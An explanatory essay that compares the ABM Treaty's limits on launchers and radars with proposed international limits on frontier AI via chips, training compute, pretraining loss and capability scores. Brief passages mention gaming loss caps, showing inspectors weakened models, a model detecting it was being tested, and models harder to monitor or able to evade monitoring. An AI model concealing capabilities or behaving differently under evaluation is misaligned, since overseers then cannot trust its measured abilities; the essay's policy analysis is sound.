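# Why AI capabilities are harder to limit by treaty than anti-ballistic missile systems

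## What the ABM Treaty limited, and the argument that AI is different

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit weapons that destroy long-range nuclear missiles in flight. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It entered into force that October and ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew. Although the two states were hostile and had both begun to build these weapons, they limited themselves to a small number for nearly thirty years.

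That record interests people who want states to agree on limits to advanced artificial intelligence. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) observes that analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and at least fifty other things, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. Some of the proposals for limits now come from the industry itself. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Governments are also discussing AI, which was among the topics of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) takes that visit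 as its starting point.

The nuclear treaties that serve as models are in poor shape. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Donald Trump announced "Golden Dome for America", a large expansion of the kind of defences the ABM Treaty once capped, in January 2025. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that anyone can rebuild the old treaty-based approach in a world of three nuclear "peers", but identifies more room for cooperation where AI and nuclear weapons meet.

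Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI often confuse two kinds of checking in nuclear diplomacy. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work inside a country to confirm that its civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Arms control verification lets each party to an agreement judge whether the other is keeping it. The ABM Treaty was an agreement of this second kind between two rivals, with no agency or inspectors.

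### What an ABM system was

A long-range ballistic missile sends a nuclear warhead through space to a target thousands of kilometres away. An ABM system tries to intercept the warhead on the way. In 1972 such a system consisted of interceptor missiles, the launchers that fired them, and radars that tracked the warhead and guided the interceptors. The Soviet Union had one around Moscow, and the United States was building one near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota to protect a field of its own missiles.

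Missile defences can undermine deterrence, the policy of preventing a nuclear attack by making sure that the victim can always strike back. A defence too weak to stop a full attack may still be strong enough to stop the retaliation. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles, and that one side also has 200 perfect interceptors covering its whole territory. If the other side fires everything, 800 missiles still get through, and the defence fails to protect the country. But if the defended side attacks first and destroys 800 of its rival's missiles on the ground, its interceptors can stop all 200 that remain, and the rival can work this out in advance.

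A cautious government plans as if the other side's interceptors might be good, even though none was ever perfect. It can build more missiles so that enough will survive and get through. It may also plan to launch early in a crisis, for fear of losing its missiles if it waits. Strategists call a weapon destabilising when it creates pressures like these. The two governments put this reasoning into the treaty's preamble, where they called limits on ABM systems "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" and expected them to lower the risk of nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of past arms control from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists ABM systems among the weapons that states have tried to regulate because they could cause instability in a crisis. The worry continued after the Cold War,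 and *Limitations on ballistic missile defense* (Lewis and von Hippel, 2018) argued that restraints on American defences could make them look less threatening to the Russian and Chinese deterrents, and so open the way to further talks.

Agreement on ABM limits took five years from the first American proposal, which NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, dates to 1967. The Soviet Union answered that any talks should also cover offensive missiles, and the United States accepted. Formal negotiations, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, opened in November 1969. By then the Soviet Union was coming to favour a deal on defences alone, while the United States insisted on at least a start on limiting offensive weapons. In 1970 the United States proposed that each country defend only its capital, but after the Soviet Union agreed, the United States tried to get more sites. The two sides settled the outline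 through private channels in May 1971. A year later they signed the ABM Treaty together with a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles.

### The treaty's mechanisms

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) has sixteen short articles. On the day of signing, the heads of the two delegations also initialled a set of interpretations, which appear in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Together, these two texts and a 1974 Protocol contain nine mechanisms.

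1. Caps on launchers and interceptors (Article III): each side could deploy at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each of two sites, which the 1974 Protocol cut to one site.
2. Limits on location (Articles I and III): neither side could defend its whole territory, and each had to keep its ABM components within a radius of 150 kilometres, at one site centred on the capital and another containing silos for intercontinental missiles.
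3. Limits on radars (Article III): each side could have ABM radars in no more than six small complexes around its capital, and two large and eighteen smaller ones at its missile field, while an agreed statement restricted powerful radars elsewhere.
4. Bans on mobile and space-based types (Article V): neither side could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles, nor launchers that fired several interceptors at once or reloaded rapidly.
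5. Rules for non-ABM equipment (Article VI): neither side could give other missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter long-range missiles, or test them "in an ABM mode", and each had to place new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward.
6. A ban on transfers (Article IX): neither side could give ABM systems or their components to other states or deploy them abroad, and an agreed statement extended the ban to blueprints.
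7. Checking by national technical means (Article XII): each side used its own satellites and other remote sensors to check compliance, and promised neither to interfere with the other's sensors nor to hide things from them deliberately.
8. A consultative commission (Article XIII): the two sides set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss doubts about compliance, ambiguous situations and possible changes to the treaty.
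9. Amendment and withdrawal (Articles XIV and XV): the parties could amend the treaty by agreement and had to review it every five years, and either could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

The limit of 100 interceptors would have meant little by itself. When the treaty was signed, the United States had 1,054 operational launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had about 1,618 in operation or under construction, according to the State Department's article-by-article explanation for the President (1972). A hundred interceptors around one city could not protect a country from forces of that size, but adding several hundred more on ships, or a network of quietly upgraded air-defence missiles, might have. The treaty prevented this by banning mobile and space-based types and setting rules for non-ABM equipment.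 The State Department called these corollary provisions, meant to make the basic limits effective.

Satellites and the commission were meant to work together. If one government noticed something odd in its own intelligence, it could raise the matter in the commission, and the other could volunteer an explanation. Neither had a right to on-site inspections, but Article XII protected monitoring from a distance. The State Department's example of a forbidden act was interfering with a satellite that was checking compliance with the treaty.

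The remaining articles let each side keep up to fifteen more launchers at test ranges, and modernise or replace its permitted equipment within the limits. Each side had to dismantle anything above the limits, under procedures that the two would agree. Article II defined an ABM system by what it did, as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", and listed missiles, launchers and radars only as its current parts, which left a way to deal with future technologies.

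The treaty required the two sides to give up very little existing hardware. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow system, and the United States could finish Grand Forks. The only site under construction that had to be abandoned was an American complex near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. When the 1974 Protocol removed the second permitted site, each side gave up the one it had not started building when it signed the treaty. The United States gave up a defence of Washington, and the Soviet Union gave up a defence of a missile field. Each kept the right to swap its choice once. The Grand Forks site went inactive in 1976, so for most of the treaty's life only the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had a working system of the permitted kind.

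On 13 December 2001 George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, saying that it prevented necessary research and testing on missile defence. Withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, after the treaty's limits had held for three decades. The next day Russia announced that it was leaving START II, a treaty on offensive weapons. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counts the ABM Treaty among agreements that succeed for a period and then break down as technology or politics changes, and adds that even partial successes can improve stability.

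### What there is to limit in AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from learned numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To train the model, a developer feeds it a great deal of data, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting weights are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it like any other, and can run the model on suitable computers.

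Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the field advances. A capability is something a model can do, such as writing software, finding security flaws or designing a protein.

Making a frontier model takes data, algorithms and computing power, which the researcher Ben Buchanan called the "AI triad". Data and algorithms are nearly impossible to control, CyberScoop reports, but only a handful of companies make the powerful chips that training requires. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a training cluster as an industrial installation with thousands of advanced chips, which needs power, cooling and fast connections between its machines. Most proposals for AI treaties therefore start from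 the chips and the buildings that house them. Daley's test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold (a set number of operations) and allow it to be monitored.

### The argument to be tested

Many people doubt that anything like the ABM Treaty could be written for this technology. Their reasoning has three steps.

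1. ABM limits held because the hardware was discrete, visible, single-purpose and countable.
2. AI capability has none of these properties.
3. ABM-style limits therefore cannot work for AI.

Each of the four properties made ABM systems easier to limit. Launchers were discrete objects, so negotiators could write rules about them. Satellites could see them, which made mechanism 7 a sufficient check without inspectors. Interceptors had only a military use, so limiting them did not hold back airlines or factories. And because launchers were countable, a cap of 100 meant the same thing in Washington and in Moscow. Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to make a similar point about offensive missiles in silos, which are large, stationary and fairly easy to distinguish from anything harmless. Vaynman and Volpe's contrasting case is biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce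 beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

People who make the argument say AI looks harder to limit on every count, including discreteness. CNAS compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology built into many other things, and likens a military ban on "AI" to a late-nineteenth-century pledge to do without industrialisation. Nobody could have said exactly what such a pledge covered, because even a civilian railway could carry troops.

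Inspectors also cannot easily see the capabilities that matter. CNAS points out that a "smart" bomb may look exactly like a "dumb" one because the difference lies in software, which a government could update as soon as inspectors had left. Anthropic compared AI with nuclear weapons in a June 2026 post, writing, "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The company added that the inputs to training are general-purpose, and that anyone who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead.

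*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts inspecting a data centre with inspecting a uranium plant. Inspectors at the plant can tell fuel for a power station from material for a bomb, because a bomb needs much more highly enriched uranium. Inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing a permitted computation from a forbidden one.

Counting AI models works no better, because a file of weights can be copied a thousand times in an afternoon, and a developer may publish it. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Gibbons quotes, Ankit Panda and Chris LaRoche argued that nothing in the nuclear world compares with the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve.

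Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the fullest case for the conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that a "count-and-cap" treaty could handle. They write that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning, a phishing campaign at noon and a protein design in the evening, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They argue that states are really competing over chips, model weights, engineers and electricity, and that neither inspections nor ceilings can deal with any of these. They want the United States to deny China these inputs unilaterally and to move as fast as it can. Their case is also partly political, since they expect Beijing to cheat on any agreement it signs. According to a footnote, Claude wrote most of the section containing the technical argument, based on a conversation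 with one of the authors, who then edited it.

Others accept much of this description of AI but still want agreements. Anthropic concludes that controlling AI is "much more challenging" than controlling earlier technologies, but argues for building the means of verification anyway. CNAS thinks a ban on all military AI is impractical but that states could limit particular uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars are shifting their focus from software, which is hard to verify, to chips, much as nuclear diplomats concentrated on uranium and plutonium. Some researchers have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the ABM Treaty as one of its precedents, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START, the 1991 treaty on offensive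 nuclear weapons, as perhaps the closest existing model. START had a withdrawal clause almost identical to mechanism 9.

A list of differences between a launcher and a file is not enough to show that ABM-style limits "cannot work" for AI. That conclusion also requires that the limits held because of the launcher's physical properties, and that every useful mechanism on the list depends on those properties. CNAS instead attributes the success of complicated treaties like this one largely to their needing agreement from only two states and applying in peacetime, when there is less pressure to break the rules. Panda holds that politics, at home and abroad, has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology. If they are right, a weapon that satellites can count may still go unlimited, and the physical differences between AI and ABM systems matter less than the argument implies.

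## What can be counted in an AI limit

The drafters of a cap have to choose what to count. If they choose poorly, a government can stay within the cap while the danger grows. A good unit for a treaty passes four tests.

1. It is discrete, so nobody can argue about whether there are 100 or 101.
2. It is hard to copy unseen: neither side can make more without the other finding out.
3. Both sides measure it alike and get the same number.
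4. It is tied to the danger, so that capping the number also caps the harm.

### How the launcher passed

The ABM launcher passed the first three tests easily and the fourth with some extra rules. According to the State Department, the 100 launchers allowed at each site included any that were under construction, under repair, mothballed or there only for training, so a government could not exceed the limit by calling a launcher a spare. It was also hard to add one in secret, because building a fixed launcher required a construction site that satellites could photograph.

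The two governments could count launchers without shared instruments. Radars were harder to assess because their power mattered as well as their number, so the governments had to agree on figures. For the smaller of the two large radars at Grand Forks, they agreed on three million watt-square metres "for purposes of the Treaty".

The number of launchers was a good measure of the danger only if the treaty also limited what each launcher could fire. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and the attacker cares how many interceptors the defender can fire in that time. The cap on interceptors covered only those "at launch sites", so a government could have stored others elsewhere. If each of the 100 launchers could reload twice during an attack, the site would have 300 shots instead of 100. If each interceptor also carried three separately guided warheads, the total would rise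 to 900, while a satellite would still see 100 launchers.

Article V prevented this by banning rapid reloading and multiple-missile launchers, and the two sides agreed that it also banned interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, however, froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and in the following years both countries put several warheads on many of their missiles.

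With the reload rules in place, the launcher count limited how many times a site could try to stop a warhead in one attack. A site with 100 launchers could make only about 100 attempts, however good its interceptors became. For AI, the question is whether any number similarly limits what a developer's models can do.

### Models, chips and training compute

Proposals for AI limits focus on five main quantities: models (or copies of their weights), chips, training compute, pretraining loss, and scores on a capability index. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A capability index combines the results of many tests into one number.

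| Unit | Discrete? | Hard to copy unseen? | Same number for both sides? | Tied to the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ABM launcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the reload rules |
| Model or copy of weights | Only by convention | No | No | Barely |
| AI chip | Yes | Mostly | Yes, after adjusting for speed | Partly |
| Training compute | No, but it adds up | Only if the chips are known | Only with agreed rules | Partly |
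| Pretraining loss | No | No | Not at present | As a floor, not a ceiling |
| Capability index score | No | No | To within several points | More closely, but only after training |

The number of models is the least useful of the five counts, though it sounds the most like a count of weapons. There is no natural definition of one model. Epoch AI, a research group that rates 264 models, treats versions of GPT-4o released on different days as different models, but combines the results of a single release tested at different levels of effort. That rule is reasonable for a ranking, but a treaty that allowed a developer ten models would not stop it from training one that does everything. The number of copies matters more, since a thousand running copies can do far more work than one, but a copy does nothing until it runs on a chip.

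Chips are physical objects, and people can't copy them the way they can copy a file. They differ in speed, so a fair cap would count them in units of a reference chip, much as the 1972 negotiators rated radars in watt-square metres. Chips are also much smaller than launchers, so a government could move them in ordinary freight, and its rival would need records of where each one went after it left the factory.

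Chips differ from launchers on the fourth test. A launcher that could not reload quickly had one shot per attack, but a chip that finishes one computation can start the next immediately. The compute available for training is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of time they are busy, and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and are busy 40 per cent of the time complete about 10^25 operations in thirty days and 10^26 in ten months. A cap on chips therefore limits how fast a developer can compute, but sets no fixed limit on the computation used to train any one model.

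Chips are also used for many things besides training more capable models, which raises the question of whether to count every use. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies spend on improving AI. They set three tests for a workable definition of that activity: restricting it should slow progress substantially, companies should not be able to escape the restriction by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on what the definition covers. They observe that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does, passes all three. The ABM Treaty similarly counted mothballed and training launchers, so the two sides did not have to argue about what a launcher was for.

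Westover and Sheffield nevertheless prefer a narrower definition, because they want companies to be able to use the rest of their compute for safety research and outsiders to keep access to the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. But any exemption requires someone to know what the chips are doing, which can't be learned by counting them.

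Training compute is more specific to an individual model. Most existing thresholds are based on it, and a developer can calculate it from its own records. Outsiders have to estimate it, and Anthropic revealed in December 2026 that outside estimates for its models had usually been too high. Two governments would also have to agree on what to count, such as whether to include failed runs, later stages of training, and the compute other models used to produce training data. Better training methods also let developers get more capability from the same compute.

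### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use pretraining loss, a measure of the model itself, to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

During pretraining, a model reads a large body of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. To measure loss, the developer gives the model text that it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

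L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the correct token a 40 per cent chance has a loss of 0.92, and one that always gives it a 50 per cent chance has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

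Pachocki argues for using loss as the unit on the grounds that AI's general abilities come mainly from training a better predictor, and that developers then harness those abilities with other methods. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, and it does not hit a maximum score as ordinary tests do. Developers can measure it before the later stages of training, and it may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone.

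OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses to start the process. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken almost a year and a half.

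Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of that curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Nobody can say with confidence what a given loss means in practice, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

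Loss is even harder to compare between companies. Claude 1, which Anthropic released in March 2023, has a published loss of 0.313, while OpenAI's far more capable GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. A treaty that banned every model with a loss below 0.70 would have banned Claude 1 and allowed GPT-6.2 Astra.

The companies test on different data and express the result in different units. The units differ partly because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, as Davidmanheim points out, so two models that predict a passage equally well can have different losses. If the negative logarithms of the probabilities add up to 12 for each model, the loss per token is 1.0 for a model that divides the passage into 12 tokens and 0.75 for one that divides it into 16.

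A third party could make loss comparable across models by assembling one test set for everyone and measuring loss per character of text instead of per token. The test set would have to stay secret, since a developer who had seen it could train on it, and someone would have to run it on each model. Rival American companies could probably find an auditor they both trusted, but the United States and China would find it harder.

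### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published the losses of Anthropic's own models and called loss an excellent research tool, but said it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious problem with loss as a measure is that it leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks, rewards good results and adjusts the weights to match. Since about 2024 this stage has produced very large gains. Kaplan shows this by comparing the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results, and a Chinese news report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*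 (机器之心, 2026), gives more detail.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would not reliably limit a model's score. Loss fell by 0.028 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 and by only 0.002 from GPT-4o to o3, yet the score rose by 10 points in the first case and 22 in the second. If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have been illegal, while o3, which scored 12 points higher, would have been allowed. No limit on loss could separate GPT-4o from o1, because they have the same loss to three decimal places, although their scores differ by 15.5 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise all have a loss of 0.279, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

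Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A model with very low loss is sure to be fairly capable, but one with higher loss may be just as capable after enough reinforcement learning. A treaty needs an upper bound, and the launcher cap was useful because it set one.

Developers could also game a cap on loss, since it would give them a reason to make their models look bad, when they normally want them to look good. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a research group, describes the crudest method, using a hypothetical model that is highly capable but never writes the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the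 model's loss infinite.

An auditor would catch that at once. Kaplan gives subtler examples, such as changing how training winds down, or training the model partly on some goal other than predicting the next token. Either could raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse. A company would also lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers do not pay for low loss. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. They admit that what counts as gaming may sometimes be unclear, since a company could have honest reasons for changing its training goal.

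A limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a flaw in the rewards can teach a model bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the largest, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 for misalignment and the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. On the other hand, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

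Larsen and colleagues share many of these concerns but still support a limit. They consider a simple version in which, for at least the next few months, no company trains a model with a lower loss than today's models. They conclude that it would be good but worse than other ways of slowing AI. Existing pretrained models may already be strong enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Companies would also keep discovering better training methods without using them, and these could leak or produce a burst of progress once the limit ended. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes a similar warning to Anthropic.

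The AI Futures Project answers that even a temporary delay gains time, and that companies could improve a flawed standard after adopting it. Its analysts would favor the agreement much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods. They also want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, a role that Pachocki's proposal doesn't assign to anyone.

### Scores on a capability index

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a measure taken after all training is complete, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that the gains from reinforcement learning are included. This score is also more expensive to fake, because a company that wants to lower it has to sell a worse product or lie about the one it has, and Kaplan expects auditors to catch that lie more easily. The argument only works if the developer has customers. A government that wanted a model for its own intelligence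 agency could show inspectors a deliberately weakened version without losing any sales.

Epoch AI calculates the index from 59 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The underlying model is a simple one:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and one that is two units above it should score 88 per cent. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from a large table of results.

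Adding new benchmarks can change the scores of models that have not changed. A treaty could freeze the list of benchmarks, but newer models would eventually get nearly everything right, and their scores would be too close to tell them apart.

The estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI scores Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9). A cap at 162 would ban Fable 5 and allow GPT-5.5 Pro, although the ranges overlap too much to tell which model is more capable. Anthropic's internal version of the index scores Fable 5 at 169.9, more than seven points higher. Rival governments would care strongly about which version a treaty used.

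A model could be dangerous in one field and still get an unremarkable overall score, because Epoch AI's index includes tests of chess, writing and geography as well as hacking. A specialised model might not get a score at all, because Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results.

A limit on scores may also come too late, because a developer can't measure a model's score until the model is finished, and by then the company may already be using it. The ABM Treaty counted launchers that were still under construction. In November 2026, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on the company's internal index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model. Kaplan therefore wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's. He would also test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up AI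 research.

### The nearest equivalent to a launcher

Of the five, only the chip is an object that two suspicious governments could count, and it is the hardest to multiply in secret. A limit on chips would also cover reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss would not, because every stage of training and every experiment runs on chips. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though the size of a single training run no longer predicts the result well. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of Pachocki's proposal, calls caps on compute the best alternative.

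A chip cap would limit AI capability less reliably than the launcher cap limited missile defense. A hundred launchers allowed about a hundred shots in 1972, and still did thirty years later. A hundred thousand chips will support more capable models next year than this year, even if none is replaced, because developers keep finding better ways to use them. The 1972 negotiators could keep the launcher count a reliable measure by banning a few kinds of machinery. To do the same for a chip count, a treaty would have to restrict what developers run on the chips or what they learn about training, and neither appears in an inventory.

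Loss and index scores are closer measures of capability, but they are too easy to dispute to serve as hard caps between rivals. They would work better as triggers for inspection. A treaty could set its numerical cap on chips and require a developer to stop and admit evaluators when a model reached an agreed score.

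## Radars and data centres as visible warning signs

Chips are small, and a government could leave a stock of them out of an inventory. The negotiators of 1972 had a similar problem with interceptors, which a country could build and store indoors. So they also limited large radars, which nobody could build quickly or out of sight. Large data centres are also hard to hide, which is why Daley calls the monitoring of training compute "moderately transparent".

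### Why radars mattered more than interceptors

In Safeguard, the American system at Grand Forks, one large radar would detect an incoming warhead several thousand miles away and predict its path. A second radar would then track the warhead and guide the interceptors. According to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, scientists who opposed Safeguard called these few radars its weakest links, because the whole system depended on them and a nuclear explosion could easily destroy them.

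Older radars swept the sky by turning an antenna, but a phased-array radar steers its beam electronically and can track many objects at once, which a defence would have to do in a large attack. *NIKE-X System*, a history of an earlier American programme, names these radars and faster computers as the two advances that made more capable ABM systems possible.

Defending a whole country would have required many large phased-array radars. Each took years to build in plain view, so a rival would have seen the work long before the defence was ready. Arms controllers call it "breakout" when a country leaves or violates a limit fast enough to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. Warning time is the period between the first visible sign of a breakout and the moment it gives that advantage. With several years of warning, the other side could add enough missiles to overwhelm the new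 defence, so a country had little to gain from starting to build one.

Article I protected this warning time by banning both a nationwide defence and a "base" for one. The State Department gave radars as its example of such a base, including radars built for other purposes if they were good enough for ABM use.

### The limit of three million

To decide which radars were good enough, the two sides needed a measure of strength. They used what engineers call the power-aperture product, which the treaty calls a radar's "potential":

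potential = mean emitted power (in watts) × antenna area (in square metres)

More power produces a stronger echo from a distant object, and a larger antenna catches more of the echo. For a radar that has to search a given area of sky in a given time, one can make up for the other. If the treaty had limited power alone, either side could have built a weaker transmitter with a bigger antenna and searched the sky just as well.

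In the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, the two governments promised not to deploy phased-array radars with a potential above three million watt-square metres, which was also their agreed rating for the radar that guided the interceptors at Grand Forks. A radar's potential is its average emitted power multiplied by the area of its antenna. A radar that emits 100,000 watts through an antenna of 30 square metres is therefore at the limit and legal. Doubling the antenna's area would breach the limit unless the owner also halved the power.

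The limit had five exceptions:

- ABM radars at the permitted sites
- radars at the agreed test ranges
- early-warning radars, under the siting rule described below
- radars for tracking objects in outer space
- radars used as national technical means, to check compliance with the treaty.

The exceptions for space tracking and for checking compliance depended on a radar's purpose, which a photograph may not show. Radars were also dual-use. The State Department acknowledged that a powerful phased-array radar built for air defence or air traffic control "would have an inherent capacity for ABM use", which is why the limit applied to such radars.

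A satellite could measure the antenna's area but not the radar's power. The other side had to estimate the power from the radar's electricity supply, or from its signals once it was switched on. A moderate error did not matter much, because a radar's search range grows only with the fourth root of its potential. Doubling the antenna's area in the example above would extend the range by about 19 per cent.

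### Why early-warning radars had to face outward

Early-warning radars were the hardest case. Both governments wanted them, since a state that expects to see an attack coming has less reason to fear a surprise. But a radar that can spot warheads far away can also help to shoot them down. In 1970 the American delegation said the Soviet Hen House early-warning radars had "a significant ABM potential", and warned that the United States would regard any strengthening of the air defences around them as inconsistent with an agreement.

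Because of this danger, the treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country's territory and face outward. A coastal radar facing the sea can detect a warhead on its way to an inland city. The warhead then passes over the radar and out of its view, so the radar cannot guide an interceptor in the last minutes of the flight. The State Department said the rule was meant to minimise how much these radars could help defend "points in the interior". The rule also in effect banned new early-warning radars in other countries.

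The siting rule let each side check compliance from satellite photographs, which showed where a radar stood and which way it faced, without having to establish the radar's purpose. The owner could not easily change either the location or the direction later. In 1983 the United States announced that it had detected a large radar under construction far inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union eventually admitted that the radar violated the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

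### What satellites can establish about data centres

The largest AI data centres are at least as conspicuous as those radars. Epoch AI's survey of data centres ranks them by IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling and other overheads. At the end of November 2026, the largest Epoch AI knew of was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), at 1,246 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The 99 sites in the survey could together draw 20.4 gigawatts including cooling, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

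Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. Colossus 2 has about 1.475 million. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts get such numbers from photographs. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Then they count the cooling units and their fans. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the amount of cooling shows roughly how much power the hardware can draw. To get the number of chips, they divide that power by the amount each chip and its server need. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the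 analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure.

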